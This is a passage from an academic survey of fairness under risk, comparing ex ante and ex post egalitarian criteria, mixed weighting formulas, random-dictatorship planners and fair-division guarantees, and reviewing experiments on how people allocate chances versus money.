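Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, defend the relevance of past chances without a formula. They describe a choice in which one option is to give a good to R. The other is to toss a coin between B and G, which slightly reduces the good's value. Once the coin has landed, R is still available and would benefit a little more than the winner. They distinguish three ways of dealing with this:

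- A *myopic* official tosses the coin and then gives the good to R.
- A *sophisticated* official, as decision theorists usually describe one, foresees this change of mind and gives the good to R at the start, so nobody tosses a coin.
- A *resolute* official tosses the coin and obeys it, having decided to do so.

Bradley and Stefánsson argue that a sophisticated official who cares about chances will obey the coin as well. The toss benefited B and G by giving each a chance, and ignoring the result would take that benefit away. So obeying the coin is still the best choice after the toss, and the official can predict making it. This argument works only for someone who already agrees that a person can benefit from a chance that came to nothing.

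They add that a second toss would be unfair, because if B wins the first toss and the official tosses again, B's overall chance was only 1/4 and G's was 3/4. This is right if the official would have accepted a win for G. If the official would have tossed again in either case, the overall chances are still equal, and the only fault is that the first toss decided nothing. Benjamin's request is unfair because he asks for a second toss only after losing, which makes the overall chances unequal.

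Dynamic consistency requires only that society carry out its plan, and Epstein and Segal's society does. It implies independence only when combined with consequentialism and *reduction*, the assumption that only a plan's final probabilities matter. Epstein and Segal keep reduction and drop consequentialism. Bradley and Stefánsson think this is right for fairness, because a child who has already had a fair chance has a weaker complaint than one who hasn't. For Allais's choices they recommend keeping consequentialism and dropping reduction. Someone who wants to avoid the regret of losing a sure prize has the same reason to take it whatever risks they ran earlier, so they should give up the idea that the timing of a risk makes no difference.

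Whether people actually accept this is a separate question, and in laboratory tests some do change their minds once they know who has won.

### A planner who chooses at random

The difficulties so far come from ranking lotteries. In *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis*, Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey (2024) instead let the planner's choice be random and consider how often society should choose each option.

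Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey assume that people's choices vary too. Suppose 90% of one group but only 30% of another group of equal size prefer policy a to policy b. If everyone cares equally strongly, a utilitarian always chooses a. If members of the second group care three times as much, a utilitarian always chooses b. But people's choices don't reveal how strongly they care compared with others, so a utilitarian can't tell from those choices which policy is right. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey's planner averages the choices instead of the utilities and picks a 60% of the time.

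They derive this from a Pareto principle for choices. If everyone chooses one option more often than another, the planner must too, and likewise for any other linear comparison of probabilities on which everyone agrees. Both groups choose b at least 10% of the time, so a planner who never chooses it violates the principle. They prove that the principle holds exactly when the planner's choice probabilities are a weighted average of people's own. This amounts to drawing a person at random and doing what that person would choose, which economists call *random dictatorship*.

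They apply the idea mainly to measuring the effects of price changes, where it supports using the median person's gain or loss instead of the average. They estimate that the limits on Japanese car exports to the United States in the 1980s caused an average loss of about $319 among likely car buyers, but a median loss of about zero.

They also say that their model "does what Diamond argues for". If the planner has to give the drug to one of two patients, each patient would choose themselves, so each gets it with probability one half. No one has to compare the patients' utilities or prefer a lottery to both of its prizes. When majority voting among three people produces a cycle, the planner can likewise give each person's favourite a chance.

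But this is not quite what Diamond asked for. Of his two options, the first person prefers S, which guarantees them the good, and the second prefers T. A planner who picks one person at random and follows their preference therefore chooses S half the time and T half the time, giving the first person a 3/4 chance of the good. The planner treats the two people's choices equally but ignores that T is already fair.

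The model also does badly when a good compromise exists. Suppose the options are (10, 0), (0, 10) and (9, 9). Each farmer would take the whole stream if allowed to choose, so the planner never picks (9, 9), and each farmer expects 5 when both could have had 9 for certain. The planner's random choice satisfies the Pareto principle for choices but violates ex ante Pareto, which Epstein and Segal's social preferences satisfy. Under their formula with k = 1/4, (9, 9) scores 202.5 and the random choice scores 62.5.

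## Criteria that value both equal chances and equal results, from 1997

Many people prefer T to S because T gives both patients a chance, and J to T because under J the patients always end up equal. Neither an ex ante nor an ex post egalitarian can hold both preferences. Averaging each person's results over the states first ranks T and J equally, and measuring inequality within each state first ranks S and T equally. In *On the Measurement of Inequality under Uncertainty*, Ben-Porath, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1997) therefore rejected both orders and proposed measures that use the whole table of people and states at once.

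### Weighting people and states together

Their method starts with a *weighting*, which gives every cell of the table a weight of zero or more, with the weights adding up to 1. Each weighting produces a weighted average of the utilities. Society chooses a collection of weightings, and a prospect's score is its smallest weighted average across that collection. Mongin and Pivato illustrate this with four weightings. In the table below, "1" and "2" stand for the two people, and the last three columns give the weighted averages.

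| 1, heads | 1, tails | 2, heads | 2, tails | S | T | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The smallest averages are 0.3 for S, 0.4 for T and 0.5 for J, so society prefers J to T and T to S. S ranks last because the last two weightings put most of their weight on the second person, who gets nothing. J ranks first because every weighting puts half its weight on heads, when both people have the good.

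The two pure forms of egalitarianism also fit this method. The minimum of expected utilities takes only two weightings, each with 1/2 on each of one person's two cells. The expected minimum takes four, one for each way of choosing a person on heads and a person on tails. The class also contains averages of the two forms, such as the average of the expected Gini index and the Gini index of expected incomes. Earlier families of inequality measures left out these averages.

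Mongin and Pivato object that it isn't clear how to choose from such a wide class, or what the weights mean. It is hard to say, for example, why the first person's utility on heads should count for 0.3 and not 0.35. A weighted average of the two egalitarian criteria is easier to interpret, because it leaves only one number to choose.

### One weight for chances and results

The mixed criterion gives weight d, a number between 0 and 1, to the ex ante value and 1 − d to the ex post value, so a prospect's score is d × W(E u) + (1 − d) × E W(u). In the examples, W is the minimum. The shared gamble gives both farmers 9 on heads and nothing on tails.

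| | Minimum of expected utilities | Expected minimum | Mixed score | Mixed score, d = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| T | 1/2 | 0 | d/2 | 1/4 |
| J | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| E | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| M | 5 | 0 | 5d | 2.5 |
| Shared gamble | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

For any d strictly between 0 and 1, J is better than T and T is better than S. Society also lets the farmers take the shared gamble, which an expected prioritarian forbids, but it does not let them toss for the stream when d is below 0.8.

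Saito (2013), in *Social Preferences under Risk*, derived the formula from axioms. W has to be concave, and its scale has to rise by 1 when everybody gains 1 and double when everybody's utility doubles. The minimum and the Gini formula qualify, but the sum of square roots doesn't. Besides some standard conditions, such as transitivity and continuity, the derivation needs two axioms:

- *Dominance*: a lottery is at least as good as another if it is at least as good by both the ex ante and the ex post standard. This is a different principle from statewise dominance.
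- *Constant independence*: mixing two lotteries with the same equal outcome, in the same proportion, keeps their order.

Mixing an equal outcome such as (4, 4) into both sides seems harmless because it can't change who is ahead of whom. This axiom doesn't apply to Diamond's derivation, which mixes (1, 0) and (0, 1) with (1, 0), an unequal outcome that does change who is ahead. It also doesn't apply to the first step of the argument against Myerson's farmers, where the outcome mixed in is (0, 10).

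The proof shows that a single judgement determines d. By dominance, only a lottery's ex ante and ex post values matter. These are 1/2 and 0 for T, and 5 and 0 for M. If society finds T as good as 0.2 each for certain, its judgement of M follows. A mixture that gives M with probability 1/10 and (0, 0) otherwise has values 1/2 and 0, the same as T, so it is also as good as 0.2 each. By constant independence, M must then be as good as 2 each. The formula gives T a score of d/2 and M a score of 5d, and both match these judgements when d is 0.4. The same method works for any other lottery, because mixing either that lottery or T with a suitable equal outcome gives the two the same pair of values.

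Saito himself studies a partly selfish person rather than a planner. One of two brothers finds a single ticket to the Super Bowl and can either go secretly or tell his brother and toss a coin. In the model, which builds on work by Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, he loses some utility through guilt when he is ahead and more through envy when he is behind. Suppose he loses 0.6 for each unit he is ahead and 1 for each unit he is behind, values that Fehr and Schmidt assumed for 30% of people. Keeping the ticket is then worth 0.4 to him, while the toss is worth 0.5 by the ex ante standard and −0.3 by the ex post one, so he tosses only if d is at least 0.875. An impartial planner who uses the minimum tosses for any d above 0, because one brother goes without either way, whereas the brother who found the ticket risks losing it himself.

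### The price of the mixture

The mixed view violates independence whenever d is above 0, because it prefers T to S. It violates the indifference form of ex ante Pareto whenever d is below 1, because it prefers J to T. Raising d to 0.8 or a little more doesn't remove the conflict over the farmers' stream, because we can change the size of the prize. If the winner gets x, the toss scores dx/2 and splitting the water scores 4, so society forbids the toss unless each farmer expects more than 4/d. If d is 1/2, that is twice what each would get by splitting.

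Mongin and Pivato report Fleurbaey's objection that a weighted average may have the faults of both its parts. For example, under the Gini formula, (3 × lower + higher)/4, giving the drug to the first person scores 1/4, and tossing a coin for a drug that delay has reduced to a value of c scores c(1 + d)/4. Society therefore prefers the toss whenever c is greater than 1/(1 + d). The farmers' toss scores 2.5 + 2.5d, against 4 for splitting the water, so society allows it only if d is above 0.6. But at that level, society would rather toss a coin for a drug that has lost 37% of its value than give one person a fresh one. Lowering d to 1/10 limits the loss society accepts to a more sensible 9%, but it also forbids the toss that both farmers want.

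The same calculation applies after the coin has landed, so a mother who uses the mixed Gini formula and ignores past tosses will toss again as long as c is greater than 1/(1 + d). To stop, she needs something like Epstein and Segal's updating rule, as a pure ex ante egalitarian does.

### What the defenders offer

Gajdos and Maurin give the most interesting argument for a compromise, because it begins with a principle weaker than both ex ante Pareto and statewise dominance. Under this principle, one table is at least as good as another overall if every person's column and every state's distribution are at least as good, and it is better if any of these comparisons is strict. The principle doesn't rank E and M, because every person's column is better in M and every state's distribution is better in E.

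With a few further conditions, including one on how values change when all incomes are scaled up, they prove that a prospect's value must lie strictly between its ex post and ex ante values whenever these differ. The case of T is short enough to work through with the Gini formula:

1. Compare T with 1/2 each for certain. Each person expects 1/2 in both cases, but (1/2, 1/2) is a better distribution than (1, 0) or (0, 1). So T is worse.
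2. Compare T with 1/4 each for certain. By the Gini formula (1, 0) is exactly as good as (1/4, 1/4), so the distributions are equally good in both states. But each person expects 1/2 from T, so T is better.
3. S is exactly as good as 1/4 each. J is as good as 1/2 each, because both people share the same risk and each expects 1/2. So J is better than T, and T is better than S.

The argument depends on the word "strict". Someone who cares only about chances will deny that the better distributions in the first step make any difference, and someone who cares only about results will deny that the better prospects in the second step do. So the principle already assumes that both matter. Saito deliberately used a weaker dominance axiom that allows d to be 0 or 1. Gajdos and Maurin have shown that a person who starts with both concerns can rank all prospects consistently, but they have not refuted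 the pure views.

Their theorem allows the weight on chances to vary from one table to another. They think that Ben-Porath, Gilboa and Schmeidler had no good reason to keep it constant, or to restrict planners to the smallest of several averages. With additional axioms they derive a constant weight, and if an equal gain by one standard can always make up for a loss by the other, the weight d is 1/2. This is one of the few arguments for a particular value of d, and it is only as strong as that assumption about gains and losses.

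Another defence is that the compromise doesn't overrule anybody, because the numbers in the table are incomes. Gajdos and Maurin describe a country with two sectors of equal size. Without foreign trade, everyone earns $1,000 a month. With trade, workers in the first sector still earn $1,000, but those in the second earn $1,500 if world demand is strong and $600 if it is weak. If strong and weak demand are equally likely, trade scores 1,012.5 by the ex ante Gini standard and 912.5 by the ex post one, against 1,000 without trade. A government that uses the mixed formula therefore allows trade only if d is above 0.875.

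If these figures were von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, the government would be refusing workers a risk that they want and that affects nobody else, which is the same objection that Ann's gamble raises. If they are incomes, we can't tell from them what the workers want, and many would probably prefer the steady $1,000. Gajdos and Maurin say that they aren't adding up anyone's preferences. This is a fair reply for inequality statistics, but it doesn't help with Myerson's farmers, whose utilities already include their attitudes to risk.

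Mongin and Pivato (2021), in *Rawls's difference principle and maximin rule of allocation*, also work with incomes. They point out that Rawls and his economist critics ignored uncertainty about how much income there will be to distribute. Under such uncertainty, the instruction to favour the worst off has two readings, as in Prettenthaler's flood example.

In Mongin and Pivato's example, one person always has an income of 2.5, while the other has −1 with probability 0.3 and 4 otherwise. An insurance scheme would leave the first person with 2 and give the second 1 in the bad case and 3 otherwise. The scheme lowers the minimum of expected incomes from 2.5 to 2, so the ex ante reading of Rawls's principle rejects it. It raises the expected minimum income from 1.45 to 1.7, so the ex post reading favors it. A society that mixes the two readings adopts the scheme only if the weight d on the ex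 ante reading is below 1/3. Mongin and Pivato prove that the ex post reading is more egalitarian, but they think it misses something about equal prospects, and they recommend the mixture as the most defensible version of Rawls's principle.

Chew and Sagi (2012), in *An inequality measure for stochastic allocations*, reach similar preferences with a different formula. They start with a Gini-type formula for people's average allocations, which can't distinguish T from J, and add a quadratic term that depends on how people's results are correlated. Epstein and Segal's formula has no term that depends on this correlation.

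In their survey, Mongin and Pivato conclude that egalitarian thinkers have found relevant trade-offs between the two kinds of equality, and that apparent impossibilities can sometimes be overcome. The conflict between the two intuitions can be overcome, because a single ranking can place J above T and T above S. But the conflict with the axioms remains. A pure ex ante egalitarian has to explain why independence fails, and a pure ex post egalitarian has to explain why Pareto fails. Someone who mixes the two views has to explain both failures.

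### One person's sense of fairness

People who care about fairness in their own dealings face the same conflicts as planners. Fudenberg and Levine (2012), in *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence*, study someone who chooses between pairs of payoffs, the first for themselves and the second for another person. They assume independence only for fair coin tosses. Even prospect theory, a leading account of how people actually choose under risk, satisfies this version of the axiom.

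Suppose the chooser finds (8, 5) at least as good as (7, 7). Now a coin toss will give (1000, 0) on heads, and the chooser must pick either (8, 5) or (7, 7) for tails. Because only they had a chance of 1,000, they may feel they should be generous and prefer (7, 7). Fudenberg and Levine call this *ex ante fairness for you*, and it violates independence. So does *ex ante fairness for me*, in which someone who wouldn't normally enrich themselves at the other person's expense does so on tails because heads would leave them far behind.

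These results follow almost directly from the definitions, but they matter for economists' models of fairness. Fudenberg and Levine discuss five leading models, including Fehr and Schmidt's, all of which describe choices only among payoffs that are certain. If economists extend any of them to lotteries by taking expected utility, the people in the model do not care about equal chances.

Economists can instead replace each payoff with its expected value and then apply the model. This brings back the concern for equal chances but removes any concern for equal results. Fudenberg and Levine trace the difficulty to a condition called *correlation invariance*, under which a person's preferences about their own risks don't depend on whether they win when the other person wins. Someone who prefers J to T can't satisfy it, as a short argument shows:

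1. Fix the other person's payoffs at 1 on heads and 0 on tails. Preferring J to T means that the chooser would rather also have 1 on heads and 0 on tails than have 0 on heads and 1 on tails.
2. Now let the other person have 0 on heads and 1 on tails. By correlation invariance, the chooser's preference about their own payoffs stays the same, so they still want 1 on heads and 0 on tails.
3. But that gives exactly one of them the good, as T does, and the option they turn down gives it to both or neither, as J does. So they prefer T to J, which contradicts the first step.

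The last step assumes that swapping heads and tails makes no difference. In Saito's model, anyone who dislikes inequality breaks independence whenever d is above 0 and correlation invariance whenever d is below 1. Both impossibility results therefore apply to the mixed view, where d is strictly between 0 and 1, just as both independence and Pareto do in the social case.

Ismail and Peeters (2023), in *Social preferences and expected utility*, argue that a concern for equal chances need not conflict with expected utility. They split a person's utility into a selfish part and a social part. They measure the selfish part by imagining the person facing the same choices and payoffs with nobody else involved. The social part is whatever changes when another person is present.

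In their example, Alice can choose Left, which gives her an expected $5 and Bob $10, or Right, which gives her $15 and Bob $10. She can also toss a coin between them, which gives each person an expected $10. Alice loses 1 unit of utility when expected payoffs are unequal. Her selfish utility is 5 for Left and 15 for Right, so her total utility is 4 and 14. If her total utility follows the expected utility formula, her total utility from the toss must be 9, the average of 4 and 14. The toss makes expected payoffs equal, so her selfish utility from it must also be 9, although the average of 5 and 15 is 10. Alice must therefore dislike tossing coins when she is alone exactly as much as she likes the fairness of tossing them with Bob.

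Ismail and Peeters prove that if Alice's total utility and her selfish utility both follow the expected utility formula, the social part must as well. It then can't include a preference for equal expected payoffs, so the older incompatibility still holds in that case. Their way of avoiding it does little for Diamond, because it works only if her liking for fair draws and her dislike of private ones cancel out. Diamond was defending a preference for a toss over both of the options it decides between, and Alice never shows that preference in her actual choices. There is also no obvious reason why the liking and the dislike should be equally strong.

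### Guarantees instead of a ranking

Researchers who study *fair division*, or how to share out goods that can't be cut up, avoid the question of how to rank lotteries by setting one standard for chances and another for results, then looking for a lottery that meets both. Their usual standard is *envy-freeness*, which means that nobody values another person's share more than their own. A lottery can always achieve this in expectation, for instance by giving everything to one person picked at random. It is often impossible in the results, because if two people want one good, whoever goes without will envy the other. The standard for results is therefore looser, and requires that any envy would disappear if one good were removed from the envied person's share.

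*Best of Both Worlds*, by Aziz, Freeman and colleagues, proves that there is always a lottery that is exactly envy-free in expectation and envy-free up to one good in every result, and gives an efficient method for finding one. In this method, everyone "eats" their favourite remaining good at the same speed, and the fraction of a good that each person eats becomes their chance of getting it. The method then turns these chances into a lottery in which each person gets one good for each unit of time spent eating.

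Suppose two people both value four goods at 8, 4, 2 and 1. They eat the first two goods together in the first unit of time and the last two in the second, so the lottery gives each person one of the first two goods and one of the last two. Each expects 7.5, the same as from a coin toss for all four goods. The coin toss always ends at 15 and 0, while the most unequal result of the lottery is 10 and 5. In that case the person with 5 envies the other, but would not if we removed the good worth 8 from the other's share.

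Everyone is always eating their favorite remaining good at the same speed, so nobody would prefer another person's chances. In the results, each person values the good they get in one round at least as much as any good still available in the next, so they can envy another person only because of that person's first good.

In Diamond's case, T meets both standards and S fails the one for chances. Every result there meets the standard for results, since removing the only good always ends the envy. The two standards can also conflict with a Pareto principle. Aziz and colleagues show that in some problems no lottery meets all three of these conditions: nobody envies anyone's chances, whatever exact values lie behind people's rankings of the goods; every result is envy-free up to one good; and no result could be improved for one person without harming another. To secure efficiency, they have to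 loosen the standard for results further.

In August 2026 Barak and Talgam-Cohen compared how well the two orders of evaluation can do in choosing a site for a public facility when people report their own addresses and might lie. They considered only rules under which nobody can shorten their expected journey by lying, and divided the result by the longest journey from the best possible site. The ideal ratio is 1, and always building at one fixed person's home guarantees a ratio of at most 2.

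If everyone lives along one road, building at the leftmost or rightmost home with equal probability achieves a ratio of 1 for the largest expected journey but, as in the example with two homes, only 2 for the expected largest journey. An older rule builds at each end with probability 1/4 and at the midpoint between them with probability 1/2. Nobody's expected journey is more than half the length of the road, so this rule also achieves a ratio of 1 for the largest expected journey. Its ratio for the expected largest journey is 1.5, the lowest possible for an honest rule. The older rule therefore does as well as any honest rule can by both standards, and anyone who accepts Saito's dominance axiom should choose it, whatever their d.

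On a flat map, Barak and Talgam-Cohen's best rule keeps the largest expected journey within 1.598 times the ideal, while no honest rule can guarantee less than 1.605 for the expected largest journey. The gap could be much wider, because they have ruled out only ratios below about 1.09 for the largest expected journey. As the number of dimensions grows, the best possible ratio approaches 2 for both standards, so the advantage of judging by expectations disappears. These dimensions can represent political issues instead of places.

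## Experiments on fair chances and fair results, from 2005

Experiments can show how people choose between prospects like S, T and J, but not which choice is right. If every subject preferred the coin toss, Harsanyi could still say that they were all mistaken, as Savage came to say of his own answer to Allais. The findings still matter because both sides argue from intuitions. Diamond's case for T was that it seemed better, and Harsanyi relied on the claim that hardly anyone would want a second draw for genes. An appeal to intuition loses force if few people share the intuition, or if those who share it drop it when the same choice is presented slightly differently.

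Subjects divide money or chances of money, not von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities. This matters little when one of two similar people must win a prize, since we need only assume that either person's winning would be equally good. It matters more for E and M, where the comparison depends on the size of each person's gain. The experiments therefore bear more directly on Diamond's example than on Myerson's.

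### Giving money and giving chances

Bolton, Brandts and Ockenfels (2005), in *Fair Procedures*, studied games in which a player could reject an outcome. In one game, both players gained by agreeing but preferred different agreements, and one made a proposal that the other accepted or rejected. They added a fair proposal to the options, either an equal split or an unbiased lottery. Patterns of acceptance and rejection were similar in both cases, and the experimenters concluded that a fair draw is an acceptable substitute for a fair division. In another game, a random draw determined the offer, and players accepted a lopsided offer more readily when the draw was unbiased. No model of fairness available at the time captured these results.

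Later experiments used the *dictator game*, in which one subject decides how to split something with another, who has no say. Krawczyk and Le Lec (2010), in *‘Give me a chance!’ An experiment in social decision under risk*, recruited 128 subjects, mostly undergraduates at the University of Amsterdam, and gave each dictator ten tokens to share. In one task, each token was worth €2. In another, each token gave a 10% chance of winning €20, and exactly one of the two players would win. In a third, the chances were the same but each player had a separate draw, so both, one or neither could win.

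Brock, Lange and Ozbay ran similar tasks with 152 undergraduates at the University of Maryland (*Dictating the Risk*, 2012). The 76 dictators each had 100 tokens and a prize of $10. The table gives the average number of tokens passed to the recipient. The Amsterdam figures cover only the 35 dictators who gave something when tokens were money, because about half the dictators behaved selfishly throughout.

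| What a token is worth | Amsterdam, out of 10 | Maryland, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Money | 2.43 | 21.1 |
| A chance, with separate draws | 1.98 | 16.3 |
| A chance, with exactly one winner | 1.34 | 18.2 |

When exactly one of the two players could win, 43% of the Maryland dictators gave away some tokens, and the Amsterdam dictators gave 1.34 tokens on average. A dictator who judges only by final results and would rather win than see the recipient win would keep every token, because giving one away only makes the worse outcome more likely. The Amsterdam dictators also gave noticeably less when only one player could win than when the draws were separate. A dictator who cares only about expected payoffs should give the same amount in both cases, since the expected payoffs are the same.

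Krawczyk and Le Lec concluded that a good description needs concern for both fair chances and fair results, as in Saito's weighted formula. This may be partly because different dictators have different concerns. When they sorted the 35 generous dictators, 32% clearly fitted the view that only expected payoffs matter and 15% the view that only results matter. Another 25% fitted both, mostly because they gave so little, and 28% fitted neither. A dictator may also pass a token or two just to look decent.

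The Maryland experiment is less clear on whether final results matter to dictators. They gave slightly more when there was one winner than when there were separate draws, and neither figure differed significantly from giving money. The evidence that results matter came from two other tasks, in which dictators kept their tokens as money but each token they gave away bought the recipient a chance of a prize. Giving fell to about 15.5 in those tasks.

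Krawczyk and Le Lec disputed this inference in a 2016 comment, which Le Lec (2019) reprints in *Essais en économie expérimentale et comportementale*. A 1% chance of $10 may be worth less than ten cents to a recipient who dislikes risk, so someone who cares only about prospects could also give less. Giving chances also lets dictators hide selfish choices, because a recipient who gets nothing can't tell whether the dictator was mean or the draw was unlucky. In Amsterdam the recipients learned what the dictator had chosen. Brock, Lange and Ozbay (2016) published a reply, also called *Dictating the Risk*.

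Beaud, Lefebvre and Rosaz (2023), in *Other-Regarding Preferences and Giving Decision in a Risky Environment*, show that risk to the recipient's wealth should not affect how much risk-neutral dictators give if they judge by prospects, but should in general affect it if they judge by results. Influential formulas for inequality aversion make opposite predictions about this effect. A change in giving can therefore be evidence against a pure concern for prospects without showing which concern for results dictators have instead.

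Neither side of the 2016 exchange defends the view that only results matter. Dictators' sharing of chances when only one person can win is hard to reconcile with independence, unless they count this sharing as part of the outcome, as Broome would, or give only for appearances. All these dictators had money at stake, so their choices reflect both fairness and self-interest.

### Twenty lottery tickets

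Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues (2020), in *When Fair Isn't Fair*, removed the self-interest by asking subjects to choose between strangers. Their 702 subjects, at the University of California, San Diego, allocated lottery tickets to two poor Kenyan families, whose photographs came from the charity GiveDirectly. The family holding the winning ticket, one of 20, would receive $10. A computer had already distributed ten tickets, and the subject distributed the other ten. Subjects saw photographs of 16 families, including these two, but didn't know which family was which, so they had no reason to favour either.

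Suppose the computer's tickets are red, the subject's are blue, and the first family holds all ten red ones. Most people give all ten blue tickets to the second family, so that each family has a 50% chance of winning. The subject then learns that the winning ticket is blue, but not which blue ticket, and can redistribute the blue tickets. Many now give five to each family.

Each step looks fair, but together they favour the first family. It wins if the winning ticket is red, which has probability 1/2. If the ticket is blue, the new division gives it an even chance, so its total chance is 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4. Benjamin would have the same chance if he got his second toss.

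Andreoni and colleagues call the equal division of the blue tickets "ex post fair", but it has little to do with ex post egalitarianism. Whichever ticket wins, one family gets $10 and the other gets nothing, so someone who judges by final results is indifferent between all divisions of the tickets, before and after the news. The subjects who switch equalise chances both times, and the second time they ignore the chance that the first family already had.

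In the main version, 71 subjects distributed tickets in eight rounds and then had an unexpected opportunity to revise the last four choices if one of their own tickets had won. They revised 68.3% of those choices, and 78.9% of subjects revised at least one. Most revisions led to a five-five split. Three other groups first practised on tasks in which they already knew one of their tickets had won, but the practice didn't stop the reversals. Across all four groups, 44.3% of the pairs of choices went from equal overall chances to an equal split of the subject's own tickets. In only 17.2%, the subject equalised the overall chances and then kept that distribution.

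A utilitarian, who considers every division equally good, might produce the same figures by choosing even ones out of habit. To test this, Andreoni and colleagues offered 72 other subjects a larger prize if they moved all their tickets to the family they had favoured less. Subjects refused a bonus of ten cents in 75% of tasks and a bonus of $5 in 47%. In the case with ten red tickets, accepting the $5 would have given the first family $15 for certain, while refusing it left each family with an even chance of $10.

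Most of these preferences are therefore strict. Unless a fair draw counts as part of the outcome, they violate both independence and statewise dominance, because the rejected option gives somebody a larger prize whichever ticket wins. If a family's utility is proportional to its money, the mixed Gini formula implies turning down the $15 only when the weight d on equal chances is above 1/2.

Participants held to their revised divisions almost as firmly. After revising, 67% turned down an offer of ten cents to give all the live tickets to one family. In another group, 56% kept their revision even though going back to the original division would have saved ten cents of the prize.

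### Commitments and plans

The reversals have two possible explanations. Subjects may want equal overall chances at first and then, like the mother who keeps tossing, want something different once the news arrives. If they notice this about themselves, they should want to commit to their first choice. Alternatively, they may be following a simple rule, such as dividing equally whatever is still to be divided, in which case they would want to stay free to apply it.

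Another 72 subjects first went through four rounds with surprise revisions. In the next four they could choose in advance whether to have an opportunity to revise. They chose not to have one 40.6% of the time, chose to have one 30.2% of the time, and otherwise said they didn't care. Revisions fell from 65.3% of choices to 36.8%. This looks like good evidence for the first explanation.

But subjects who had never revised in the first four rounds chose commitment more than 65% of the time, while those who had switched both times from equal overall chances to an equal split of their own tickets chose it only 17% of the time and asked for flexibility more than half the time. Subjects who kept the option to revise then revised 85.4% of their choices. Andreoni and colleagues infer that many of those who committed just wanted to avoid entering the same answer twice.

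In the most revealing test, 46 subjects divided their tickets and then, before any news of the result, said what should happen if one of those tickets won.

| | Subjects | First division equalised overall chances | Final division or plan equalised overall chances | Final division or plan split own tickets equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise revision | 71 | 67% | 15% | 53% |
| Plan made in advance | 46 | 66% | 16% | 57% |

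The first division was already a complete plan because it settled who would win with each ticket, so subjects who wanted equal overall chances only had to repeat it. Most instead asked for an equal split, which in the case of the ten red tickets gave the first family an overall chance of 75%. They chose this before the draw, so they can't have been carried away by news of its result.

Andreoni and colleagues conclude that the most common attitude is a stable preference for a simple rule. They suggest the rule that when people's claims differ because of chance or other events they couldn't control, "the ethical course of action is to impose equality". Subjects' explanations fit this conclusion. When asked why they had revised their choice, several wrote that their reasons were the same as before, and none mentioned any tension between the two choices.

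No theory of how to rank lotteries fits this pattern. The strict preference for equal chances violates independence. Epstein and Segal's updating rule, which takes into account the branch that did not happen, implies that subjects should leave the blue tickets with the second family, but only about a sixth of the pairs of choices match this. The weighted criterion does not fit either, because with one winner its measure of equal results is the same for every division. It therefore ranks divisions by equal chances alone, and a subject who planned with it would keep the original division.

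The subjects come closest to Hammond's idea of consistency, but they violate consequentialism because they end up with different chances depending on how many stages the same choice has. Machina's mother violates it because she takes a past chance into account, whereas these subjects ignore past chances.

The result is awkward for anyone who cites popular intuition in support of Diamond. People want equal chances enough to pay for them, but many then equalize the chances again at a later stage, which undoes the overall equality they created. Harsanyi could say that subjects are sharing out of habit in a case where it makes no sense. A defender of Diamond can reply that chances over two stages are hard to work out, and that someone who saw the figure of 75% might withdraw the plan. Andreoni and colleagues did not show their subjects that figure, and they leave open how far the pattern reflects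 a reasoning error. Their subjects were also students at one university, few of them strongly conservative.

The reversals may matter for policy. Before anyone is ill, it seems fair to let insurers charge people according to their health, as long as everyone could have bought cover earlier. Once some people have fallen ill without insurance, it seems fair to forbid insurers from doing this. But forbidding it weakens the reason to buy insurance early, just as disaster relief weakens the reason to insure against disasters.

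### Splitting the prize

In one variant, subjects could choose between equal chances and a chance of equal results. The computer fixed one division of the $10, each of 61 subjects chose another, and a coin toss decided which to carry out. Suppose the computer's division is (8, 2). A subject who chooses (2, 8) gives each family an expected $5, but one family always ends up with $8 and the other with $2. A subject who chooses (5, 5) gives the families an expected $6.50 and $3.50, but half the time they end up equal. An ex ante egalitarian would choose (2, 8), and an ex post egalitarian would choose (5, 5).

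In 26.2% of cases, subjects first offset the computer's division, then switched to an equal division when they learned that their own would take effect. In another 26.2%, they chose the equal division at the start and kept it. In only 9% did they fully offset the computer's division and keep that choice, and in 13.9% they partially offset it and kept that choice.

An ex post egalitarian would choose the equal division both times, but so would somebody who overweights small probabilities and doesn't care about equal chances. The partial offsets could reflect a compromise between the two kinds of equality, or ex ante egalitarianism combined with the view that an extra dollar does less good the more a family already has. The variant shows that people disagree more once equal results are possible, but not exactly why.

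Andreoni and colleagues know of only one earlier study related to such reversals. In 2016 Trautmann and van de Kuilen found that players revised their choices with modest frequency after chance had favoured one of them, but each player had a selfish interest in the outcome.

### Experiments since 2020

Recent experiments also show that comparisons with others affect choices under risk, but they complicate the idea that people like a fair draw. In *Sharing or gambling?*, Grimm, Kocher and colleagues (2020) studied choices between sharing a sum with another person and a lottery that gives all of it to one of them. This resembles the farmers' choice between E and M. They compared these choices with identical ones that subjects made alone. Subjects took more risk in company than alone when the comparison with the other person was unfavourable to them, and little or no more when it was favourable.

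If this is typical, we can't tell how much a farmer wants to toss for the stream by watching the farmer gamble alone. Myerson's argument still holds when the utilities include envy of the neighbour, but those utilities may differ from the ones inferred from private gambles.

*Rituals of Reason* (2025), by Elias Bouacida and Renaud Foucart, studies attitudes to the draw itself. Subjects chose how to award a prize to half of them, either by an open lottery or by a procedure that was just as unpredictable and gave the same rate of success but didn't involve explicit randomisation. Bouacida and Foucart found that subjects were averse to the lottery. They ran the first experiment online in 2021 and the second in 2023, with a representative sample of 600 US residents (Bouacida and Foucart 2024, *Data Analysis for the Paper*).

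This doesn't contradict a preference for T over S, because both procedures gave equal chances and S does not. But the two procedures are equally good under every theory that depends only on probabilities, including Harsanyi's sum, Epstein and Segal's formula and Saito's. The finding also counts against Saunders's defence of artificial lotteries, and it fits the outcry over school places in Brighton and Hove. Officials who kept chances equal but hid the randomness to win public approval would lose the protection against partiality that Judge Baldwin valued in drawing lots, because nobody could check that the draw was fair.

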